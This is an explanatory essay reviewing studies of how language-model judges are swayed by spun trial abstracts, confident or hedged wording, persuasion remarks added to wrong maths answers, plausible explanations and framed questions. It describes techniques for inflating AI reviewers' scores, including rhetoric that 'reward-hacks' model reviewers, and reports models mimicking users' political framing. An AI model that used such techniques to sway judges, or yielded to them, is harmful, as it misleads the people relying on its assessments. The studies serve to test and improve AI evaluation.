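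An improvement from 11.4% to 14.4% is better evidence of a benefit than 19.9% against 21.8%, so even a perfect judge might score the two versions differently. If the evidence justified a 5 for the spun version and a 3 for the neutral one, two points of the four-point gap would be reasonable and the other two would be absorption. Yun and colleagues call the models' larger gaps erroneous, but their design can't separate the reasonable part of a gap from the absorption.

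The reasonable part of the increase is probably smaller than it looks. Researchers always know their primary result, so an abstract that omits it strongly suggests that the result was disappointing, much as a pitch without revenue figures suggests that revenue is weak. On the other hand, every trial in the set had failed on its primary outcome, so a judge whose ratings were right on average across successful and failed trials would still look too optimistic here.

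The neutral versions may not be neutral either. A hazard ratio between 0.74 and 1.14 is compatible with treatment A slowing the disease by a quarter or speeding it up slightly. "As effective as" therefore overstates the case for the drug, and "not more effective than" can be read as overstating the case against it. The question also makes the scores harder to judge. A cancer drug that does as well as an established one is beneficial to patients even if it is no better, so a high score for the breast cancer trial isn't clearly wrong.

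Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, show how much a plain version can push readers the other way. They invented a trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four abstracts for it, one for each combination of spin or no spin and a significant or non-significant primary result. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil. Only the uncertainty around that result differed, so the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the drugs were equally good) was 0.04 in the significant version and 0.06 in the non-significant one. The 297 readers, four-fifths of them students, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Naranex was better.

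With a p-value of 0.06, the median answer was 1 without spin and 6 with it. With a p-value of 0.04 and no spin, the median was 7. The evidence in the two plain abstracts is nearly the same, so readers who went from 7 to 1 reacted to the phrase "no statistically significant difference" far more than the numbers warranted. Spin may have partly corrected that overreaction, although the spun abstract did so with flattering subgroups and phrases such as "much better".

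A cleaner test of wording would state the primary result in both versions and change only the conclusion. Researchers in Japan ran such a test in 2017 with 622 primary care physicians and five abstracts, and found that overstated conclusions changed the perceived benefit by just 0.07 points. Physicians who read the overstated conclusions also rated them as less valid. If people respond mainly to which results they are shown, models might too, and the 3.38-point difference in the models' ratings would then come mostly from the selection of results. Repeating the Japanese study with models would show whether it does.

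Yun and colleagues also tested whether their result held outside cancer, and that test provides some evidence on this. They took 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research and had GPT-4o write the neutral versions. The average gap fell to 1.99 points, which they attribute to a model having written the neutral versions. This could be because GPT-4o, if it had only the abstract, could tone down the language and delete claims but could not restore a result the abstract left out. In that case, 1.99 may be closer to the effect of wording. But GPT-4o may also have left in some of the spin, and the trials were different, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

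### Models that recognised the spin

In a separate task, Yun and colleagues explained spin to each model and asked whether an abstract contained any. Half of the 60 abstracts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models averaged 67%. Several of the weakest gave the same answer for every abstract, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. The abstracts had been public for a decade, so some models may have seen them in training. But in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model detected spin in a different set of 60 reference abstracts with 95.8% accuracy.

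Models that were good at detecting spin still rated treatments higher when the report was spun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never missed spin when asked about it, yet it rated the spun versions 2.50 points higher. The six best detectors, all more than 80% accurate, showed the same pattern, and most had a wider gap between ratings than the clinicians did. The rating prompt did not mention spin, so a model could have been able to detect it without doing so while rating.

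Yun and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of spin by combining the two tasks. In one approach, they told the model in the rating prompt whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct answer or the model's own earlier verdict. In another, they asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then give its rating in the same reply. The table shows the average gap in perceived benefit under each prompt, and GPT-4o Mini's scores for the colposcopy trial.

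| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 further pairs | Colposcopy trial, spun / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 | 7 / 3 |
| With the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 | 6 / 2 |
| With the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 | 7 / 2 |
| Detect, then rate | 1.14 | not stated | 4 / 2 |

On the cancer abstracts, having models detect spin before rating the treatment removed about two-thirds of the gap in ratings between spun and unspun abstracts, more than giving them the correct labels did. Detecting spin first helped less on the further abstracts, where the correct labels worked best. The models' own labels had no effect on average there, which is unsurprising because the models detected spin in those abstracts with only 60% accuracy.

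However, a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. All three prompts also told the model to treat the contents of a spun abstract "with a higher level of skepticism". A model could follow this instruction by taking a few points off anything labelled as spun, without reading the statistics more carefully. When the labels are correct, this penalty would lower only the spun version's rating in each pair, which would shrink the gap.

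The results for individual models show signs of this. When AlpaCare detected spin first, its gap went from 6.05 points to −1.29, so it rated the spun versions lower than the neutral ones. Med42 70B, another medical model, still had a gap of 3.60. Averaging AlpaCare's overcorrection with Med42 70B's undercorrection gives a gap closer to zero than either model's. The colposcopy scores show a different problem, since the correct label lowered both of GPT-4o Mini's scores by a point and left the gap at 4.

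One could check this by putting the warning on abstracts that have no spin. If their scores fell just as far, the model would be reacting to the warning itself. Such a judge would penalise honest authors whenever its spin detector wrongly flagged their abstracts.

### Summaries for the public

Models also rewrite medical research for people who can't follow the original. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models summarise every cancer abstract in language a ten-year-old could understand, then had three of the models rate the treatments from the summaries alone.

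Spin raised the models' ratings about as much when they read summaries of the abstracts as when they read the abstracts themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated treatments 2.47 points higher from summaries of spun abstracts and 2.50 points higher from the spun abstracts. For GPT-4o Mini the figures were 3.59 and 3.57, and for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, they were 4.32 and 4.40. Which model wrote the summary made little difference.

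Two Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summaries of a childhood leukaemia trial show how this happens. According to the summary of the spun abstract, the treatment didn't really change how long the children lived, but it helped their blood counts, and girls who took it did better than boys. The summary of the neutral abstract mentions neither the blood counts nor the difference between girls and boys, and ends by explaining that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine. Both summaries are fairly faithful to their sources. A model that accurately summarises a selective abstract will repeat that selection, and it would need the full paper to correct it.

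The first summary omits most of the warning signs that an expert could have used, such as confidence intervals and the label "secondary outcome", so a parent reading it would not see them. No people rated the summaries, so their effect on parents or patients is unknown. Patients reacted strongly to spun news stories, which suggests that this effect could be larger than the effect on clinicians.

### Newer models

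As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Today's leading models could have much smaller gaps, because they are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and often reason at length before answering, which the original prompts did not allow. But capability didn't predict resistance to spin very well among the older models. Llama 3 70B, for example, had a gap of 4.40, twice that of Llama 3 8B.

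The most closely related newer study, *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026), tested models on a factual question rather than asking for their opinion. Three OpenAI models judged whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. The best, a reasoning model from December 2024 called o1, was right for 92% of the trials when it read only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when it read the title and the whole abstract.

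The model o1 judged ten failed trials successful when given only the conclusions but not when given the title and whole abstract. In six of these, the conclusions omitted the primary outcome. Two of the others had no obvious spin, and o1 mistook the comparison treatment for the new one. Koechli and colleagues sampled trials at random, so most of the reports were probably less slanted than the 30 cancer abstracts. Even so, o1 could usually find the primary result when the abstract contained it and the prompt asked for it. A reader who wants to know whether a trial succeeded should therefore ask the model that question directly and give it more than the authors' conclusions.

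## Do confident wording and persuasive remarks raise a model's scores?

Spun trial abstracts often differ from plain ones in both the results they report and their wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. Research papers allow a cleaner test, because a language model can rewrite a whole paper without changing its results. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), half of which the conference had accepted. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each.

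The two versions differ mainly in their use of hedges and boosters. *Hedges*, such as "may", "suggests" and "likely", weaken an author's commitment to a claim, and *boosters*, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", strengthen it. Opus 5 had to use fewer hedges and more boosters in the confident version, and the reverse in the cautious one. In both, it had to keep every number, citation and technical term, without changing the strength or scope of the scientific claims. It rewrote each section without seeing the others, so that it couldn't bring in material from them.

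Automated checks suggest that the rewrites mostly preserved the original content. About 80% of sentences in the confident versions and 72% in the cautious ones were identical to the originals, and measures of similarity in meaning and vocabulary were all above 0.99 out of 1. AlignScore, a model that rates whether two texts are factually consistent, gave the confident versions 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. The cautious versions' score rose to 0.935 when the researchers deleted hedges and boosters before comparing.

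Rewriting still changed some of the meaning. Macharla Vasu and colleagues print rewritten passages from their own paper. Where the original says that papers in different styles "also differ" in quality, the confident version says they "invariably differ". Another sentence says that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, but the confident version says it "preserves" that content, which turns a requirement into a claim of success. These changes are small, but a reviewer could reasonably react to them.

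### Scores from six model reviewers

Six models then reviewed the papers, seeing one version at a time and rating it from 1 to 10. Their training data ended before 2026, so they could not have learned which papers ICLR accepted. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance. The last two columns of the table give the share of papers that a model accepted in only one of the two versions.

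| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

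All six models scored the confident versions higher on average, by 0.14 points (GPT-5.5) to 0.78 points (GLM 4.7). They also rated them sounder, more significant and better supported by evidence, so the higher scores didn't reflect only clearer prose.

Some of the changed decisions are noise. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviews the same paper repeatedly, its ratings have a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so they will often cross the threshold by chance. Subtracting the last column from the one before it removes most of this noise and leaves a net advantage for confident wording of about 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12 for GLM 4.7, and 5 each for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision because they accepted nearly everything.

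Opus 5 also rewrote each paper to resemble the English of native and of non-native speakers, without introducing mistakes, and this made almost no difference to the ratings. Confident wording influenced even Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ratings of the original papers were closer to the human average than another human reviewer's were. It favoured the confident version seven times as often as the cautious one.

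### A reward for confidence or a penalty for hedging?

The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the cautious versions had 13.6. The confident versions were therefore close to the originals in hedging, while the cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals. Much of the gap in scores could be a penalty for unusually heavy hedging.

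The scores for the originals support this. All six models rated the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the confident versions below the originals, and the other two models' scores for the confident versions and the originals did not differ significantly.

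The originals are an imperfect baseline, though, because Opus 5 had not rewritten them. Opus 5 was also told to delete every mention of an appendix from its versions, which could have made them look less complete. The native and non-native versions are a better comparison because they went through the same process and contain close to the original numbers of hedges and boosters. Every model's average score for the confident versions is within about 0.1 points of its averages for these two. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave all three about 4.7, so its half-point drop from the originals comes from the rewriting and not from the confidence. Every model scored the cautious versions lower than the native and non-native ones, so on this comparison nearly all of the effect is a penalty for hedging.

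Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested three of the models with hedges and boosters edited separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions, up to 7.0 per 1,000 words, lowered all three models' ratings. Removing the added boosters lowered only the ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered all three models' ratings further, perhaps because a sentence that is both hesitant and emphatic reads badly. A program made these edits using word lists and simple rules, so awkward sentences may also explain part of the drop from added hedges.

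A penalty for hedging isn't clearly a mistake. If authors almost always sound sure of their results, a paper full of "may" and "appears" suggests that its authors have doubts, as a lukewarm pitch would. But the reviewer also has the tables, which are the same in both versions, so it should rely on tone much less than an investor reading a two-page pitch does. In practice, the penalty hurts unusually careful authors, and an advocate who already writes as confidently as everyone else gains little by adding "clearly".

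### Claims to be new

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, found a similar asymmetry for claims of novelty. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers along six dimensions, once in each direction, and had five model reviewers rate the results. More assertive claims of novelty raised ratings by 0.19 points on average, while more cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. For claims about how widely the findings apply, the gain was 0.14 and the loss was 0.29. Making the vocabulary and syntax more sophisticated or simpler made almost no difference.

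How the paper presented its evidence had the largest effect. Emphasising favourable comparisons raised ratings by 0.29 points, and playing them down lowered ratings by 0.30. This change is less purely about wording than hedging is, because emphasising favourable comparisons is partway to selective reporting. The rewriting models could also change tables, captions and the discussion of results. They were told to preserve the reported values, but the automatic checks covered items such as citations, labels and code.

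The effect also depended on which model did the rewriting. When Opus 4.8 applied all six favourable changes at once, ratings rose by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.5. A second, stricter prompt didn't reduce the effect of assertive wording. It required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Ratings fell by 1.36 points overall, but the gap in ratings between assertive and cautious claims of novelty grew from 0.47 to 0.61.

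They found that papers a reviewer had first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points on average when the evidence was presented favourably, while those first rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. This could mislead an author. Rewriting might help weak papers most, but random variation would produce the same pattern, because a paper with an unluckily low first rating will tend to get a higher one next time, whatever happens to the text. Comparing the favourable and unfavourable versions avoids this problem, since both start from the same paper.

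Real abstracts show the same association on a much larger scale. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT models had rated the articles from their titles and abstracts on the assessment's scale of one to four stars. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" or "an innovative approach". Articles with these phrases scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher than those without them in each of four broad subject groups.

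The advantage was mostly for originality. In medicine and the life sciences, abstracts with such a phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality and only 0.002 higher for rigour. The claim itself may have raised ChatGPT's scores, but researchers who write "the first attempt" may also usually have made one. Kousha and Thelwall note that their data can't separate these explanations. The assessment had also deleted its expert scores for individual articles, so they had to compare ChatGPT's ratings with departmental averages.

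Experiments on abstracts make it more likely that wording is part of the cause. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which another group changed the abstracts of 80 rejected papers. Model reviewers' ratings rose when the new abstract stressed novelty or overclaimed. But ratings also rose after simple rephrasing, so some of the gain may have come from having a model write the abstract.

### Do model reviewers check what they read?

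A claim of novelty or superiority should carry little weight with a reviewer who can check it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 submissions to test whether models check a paper's claims. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted a table, and others reversed a trend or misdescribed a figure. Another kind overstated the results, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Each paper still contained the evidence that contradicted its errors.

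The two models he tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when also told to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures. Neither model noticed a reversed trend under the ordinary prompt. Pixtral-Large found about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when its p-value was 0.08.

Their ratings also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Given only the text, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, including clear rejections, which human reviewers had rated 3.4. When the models were also given the papers' figures, they gave higher ratings and found a smaller share of the errors. Half of the reviews written without seeing the figures described them anyway.

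Both are older open models, much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would miss an error. Alharbi also didn't measure how many of the errors human reviewers would find. The results do suggest that confident wording can work on a weak reviewer because the reviewer accepts an overclaim without ever comparing the sentence with the table.

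### Wrong answers with a persuasive remark

The right score for a mathematics solution does not depend on the author's tone, so unjustified shifts in score are easier to identify. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes to problems from six test sets, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level mathematics. Fourteen models, the newest from April 2025, scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The researchers then added remarks based on seven persuasion techniques and had the models score the solutions again.

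The table gives the average percentage change in three models' scores across the six test sets.

| Technique | What the added remark tells the judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have approved this kind of reasoning before | +4.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | I worked hard and trust that you will reflect it | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Identity | A model that values logic will agree | +4.6 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
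| Authority | A mathematics expert validated this | +4.6 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | You have the expertise to see that this is right | +0.5 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree | +0.6 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| Pity | I did this in difficult circumstances | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

These effects are small. The largest increase for any of these models was 8.0%, when the score from GPT-3.5 Turbo on one test set rose from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Without persuasion, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions between 3.88 and 4.40, and even GPT-4o gave them between 2.58 and 3.29. A solution with a single slip deserves some credit, but leniency towards errors probably inflated the scores more than the remarks did.

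Hwang and colleagues overstate the result for GPT-4o when they describe every judge as vulnerable. The score GPT-4o gave fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and test set. Their average for each technique includes only the cases in which the score rose, so it would be positive even if the remarks only added noise. GPT-4o seems to have marked answers down for some remarks, especially the one about majority opinion.

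Some remarks raised scores fairly reliably, and combining them worked better. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, appeals to consistency and identity together raised scores by 6–11%, depending on the test set. Telling that judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because the remark often reappeared in its justification for the score.

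### A plausible explanation does the damage

The remarks about expertise and effort had nothing to do with the mathematics. Advocates are usually subtler and give reasons. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reasons on 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw a picture, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question and a proposed answer, which it had to accept or reject. The proposed answers, 96 wrong and 84 right, came from GPT-5.4 mini.

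The model that produced the answers also wrote the explanations. Some were the step-by-step reasoning it produced along with the answer, some were plain justifications, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning, 29.7% with a plain justification and 29.9% with a persuasive argument. Deliberate persuasion was therefore no more effective than ordinary reasons.

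Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had no correlation with how much the explanations reduced correct rejections. Explanations that used threats had the most rhetoric and information-dense ones the least, but they reduced correct rejections by similar amounts, about 15 and 14 percentage points. The explanation's subject mattered much more. Generic text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them far more likely to reject it.

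Explanations also made the judges accept more right answers. They had wrongly rejected 23.3% of these without an explanation and rejected 12.6% with a plain justification. To find out whether the judges had become better informed or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′*) from the general readiness to accept an answer (*c*):

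d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A lower *c* means the judge accepts more readily. Calculated from the average rates, d′ rose from 0.54 to 0.61 with plain justifications, while *c* fell from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became much more lenient but hardly any better at telling right from wrong. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately, the average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

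The base rate supports the same conclusion. Only 47% of the answers were right, but the judges accepted about 67% of all the answers without explanations and 78% with plain justifications. They were too optimistic even without explanations, and the explanations made them more so. Accuracy reflects little of this change. It fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers, which nearly made up for the additional wrong ones they accepted.

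The judges could answer only about half of these questions correctly on their own, so they may often have had no confident verdict for the explanation to overturn. But even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given generic text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when given a plain justification. The share rose from 62% to 68% for Gemini and from 28% to 39% for Luna. Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images, though, so its resistance may not be general. The finding about rhetoric matters most for a pitch, because an investor who deletes the boasts but keeps a coherent story about why the company will succeed may have removed the less harmful part.

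### Wording in the question

The person using the judge can also introduce slant through the wording of the question. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues asked 14 models each question in a positive and a negated form, for example whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to exactly one of these. On average, GPT-5 gave incompatible answers to 5.8% of the pairs, and most of the other large models did so for 6–8%. The small models Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B gave incompatible answers to 60% and 66%, respectively.

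When models contradicted themselves, Llama models leaned slightly towards answering yes to both forms of the question, and OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards answering no to both. GPT-5 did worst at judging whether a response gave someone real help with a prohibited goal, with 10.7% of its answers incompatible. Some of this inconsistency could be ordinary variation between runs, but it matters for a safety review because "Is this system safe?" and "Is this system unsafe?" should lead to the same verdict.

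A single word can have a much larger effect on older models. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 300 simple comparisons with known answers, such as which of two people spent more time on home repairs. Putting "more", "less" or "equal" in the prompt shifted wrong answers towards that word. The models rarely chose "equal" by mistake when the wording was neutral, but when the prompt included the word, the rate of that error reached 94% in the worst case. An aside that one person "often spends more" had a similar effect to a leading question. Step-by-step reasoning helped, probably because working out the totals gives the answer, whereas a judge reasoning about a persuasive remark can simply repeat it.

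Political vocabulary also changes which side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about disputed policies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and swapped terms that opposing sides prefer, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Responses to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. They call this *ideological mimicry*, a shift towards the political position that the user's language suggests.

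This isn't strictly absorption, because a policy opinion has no correct value to compare it with and the paired terms don't mean exactly the same thing. But an advocate's vocabulary can reach a judge in the same way, through the wording of the question. An investor who has just read the dental pitch might ask the model whether "the leading scheduling platform for dentistry" will be profitable in five years. The investor's question then includes the founder's claim, and an experiment that varied only the pitch would miss the effect of that wording.

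## Do a model's probability estimates follow the account it is given?

If a model is asked how likely a company is to succeed and, separately, how likely it is to fail, the two answers should add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) used this fact to look for a lean towards good outcomes in 16 models from eight developers, all older than the leading models of late 2026. The method doesn't require the true probabilities, which nobody knows for invented cases such as an imaginary student taking an exam.

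They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, exercise routines, small businesses and public policy, each uncertain enough that a reasonable estimate could lie anywhere from 20% to 80%. The model read a scenario and estimated the chance of the good outcome. In a separate run, it read the same scenario and estimated the chance of the bad one. From each pair of answers they calculated

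Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the second answer implies. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and, when asked about failing instead, a 20% chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a negative Skew pessimistic and a positive one optimistic. This pair of answers was unusual for GPT-5.4, whose average Skew over all the scenarios was +10.0.

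Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Translating the scenarios made much less difference than changing the model.

To see where the lean comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 *base models*, trained only to predict text, with chat versions trained further to follow instructions. The chat version's Skew was lower in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and higher in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. It was 53.5 points higher in the one Gemma pair and 2.8 points lower in the one Mistral pair. The further training clearly changes the answers, but base models are an awkward baseline. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the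 Mistral base model did so 11% of the time. Another Llama base model, Llama 3.2 1B, had a Skew of −33.7, which looks more like confusion than pessimism because it means that the model's chances of success and failure added up to only about 66%.

### Optimism, or agreeing with the question?

The formula for Skew can be rearranged:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Skew treats success and failure the same way, so swapping the two answers doesn't change it. A model that gives a company a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure has a Skew of +15. So does a model that gives a 45% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure, although it rates failure as more likely. A model that answered 60% to every question would have a Skew of +20 while rating both outcomes equally likely. Skew therefore measures how far a model overestimates whichever outcome the question names.

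Cho and Koshiyama partly accept this. They split Skew into the sum of two parts, the distances of the average success answer and the average failure answer from 50. For GPT-5.4-mini, both parts were well above zero, and they attribute its positive Skew to this joint inflation rather than to optimism. The table gives the averages for the six models they analysed this way. The last column averages the success answer with the chance of success implied by the failure answer, which cancels any tendency to agree with the question.

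| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Success, using both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 are all classed as optimistic, yet on average they gave failure a higher probability than success. When both answers are used, the six models' estimates fall between 46% and 51%, and the supposedly pessimistic Sonnet 4.6 is about level with Haiku 4.5. No one can say which of these figures is too high. Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet's failure estimates as nearly accurate because they average about 50%, but 50% is only the middle of the scale.

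They also argue that the effect isn't sycophancy. Changing the subject of the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "a close friend" moved the answers by less than two points. This is reasonable evidence that the models weren't trying to please anyone, but it doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing with the question, which would appear whoever the scenario was about.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence against such a habit. Braun gave five models, including GPT-4o, thousands of questions about legal texts. When he changed a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") into a yes/no question in English, all five models moved towards "no", whereas people tend to say yes regardless of content. Most of the models still favoured "no" when he asked whether they *disagreed*, so their answer wasn't simply a negative judgement of the clause. But giving a one-word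 verdict on a contract is a different task from estimating a probability, and newer models may lean the other way. In the forecasts of research results described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o leaned towards "no" and GPT-5.4 slightly towards "yes".

Forecasts of real events fit the idea that models overestimate whatever the question names. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, without giving them any news. On average, they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 points. Optimism is a poor explanation, because "yes" means the event happened, whether or not it was welcome. Caution might be a better one, because if most of the events in a set don't happen, a model that stays near 50%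 when unsure will overestimate them.

A smaller test by Cho and Koshiyama shows that the label can mislead. They asked seven models to rate how strongly they would recommend a course of action and, separately, the alternative, which was usually to hold back. Six had a negative Skew, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, −69.6, so its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 100. It gave low ratings to both acting and holding back, so it did not choose the cautious option.

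Skew is still useful as a measure of inconsistency. With GPT-5.4, an investor who asks for the chance of success will get an answer about 10 points higher, on average, than one who asks for the chance of failure and subtracts it from 100. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) proposed a similar check on an event and its negation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) explains that models fail such checks because forecasting systems ask about each event separately and nothing makes the answers agree. Asking both questions and averaging, as in the table's last column, removes the inconsistency but not any effect of the founder's pitch, which the model reads both times.

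### One added sentence

A second test in *OptimismBench* comes closer to advocacy. Cho and Koshiyama added either one favourable or one unfavourable sentence to the scenarios. In their examples, a founder has either ten years of industry experience or no experience of start-ups, and a start-up has either kept several customers for multiple contracts or seen its expenses grow almost as fast as its revenue. GPT-5.4's estimates were 20.5 points higher with the favourable sentence than with the unfavourable one, and Claude Sonnet's were 25.8 points higher.

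Not all of the gap is absorption, because most of these sentences are real evidence. An experienced founder, for example, probably does have a better chance than a novice. The size of the gap shows how much a single sentence moved the estimates. If GPT-5.4's estimates are equally far from 50% on either side, a gap of 20.5 points means the odds of success are about 2.3 times as high with the favourable sentence as with the unfavourable one. For Sonnet the figure is about 2.9. The scenarios are imaginary, so they provide no standard for judging these ratios, but someone could compare them with the records of experienced and inexperienced founders.

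The favourable sentences also moved the estimates more, by 13 to 15 points from the plain scenario, compared with 7 to 10 for the unfavourable ones. That difference would benefit a founder, but nobody matched the sentences for strength, so the favourable ones may have been better evidence. All the sentences were in the voice of a neutral narrator, so this test can't show whether a model would apply the extra doubt that a founder's own statement about customer loyalty deserves.

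Cho and Koshiyama's results suggest that models' estimates don't track the strength of evidence very precisely. They gave five models, including Sonnet and Opus 4.6, scenarios in which the evidence became steadily stronger or weaker, so the estimates should have moved in one direction. In English, the estimates moved the wrong way in 28–33% of comparisons. Some of these reversals may be noise between runs. Even so, a model's estimate can move 20 points in response to one sentence when the model doesn't reliably distinguish stronger evidence from weaker.

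### Stated base rates and a warning

Cho and Koshiyama included 15 questions that stated the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as the chance of admission to a programme that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model gave the correct figure, and the lean disappeared. This suggests that an investor should tell the model how often comparable companies succeed, but the test was much easier than judging a pitch. The models only had to repeat a number or do simple arithmetic, with no enthusiastic account to weigh against it. If the founder supplies the base rate, a model that repeats it could be absorbing the founder's optimism.

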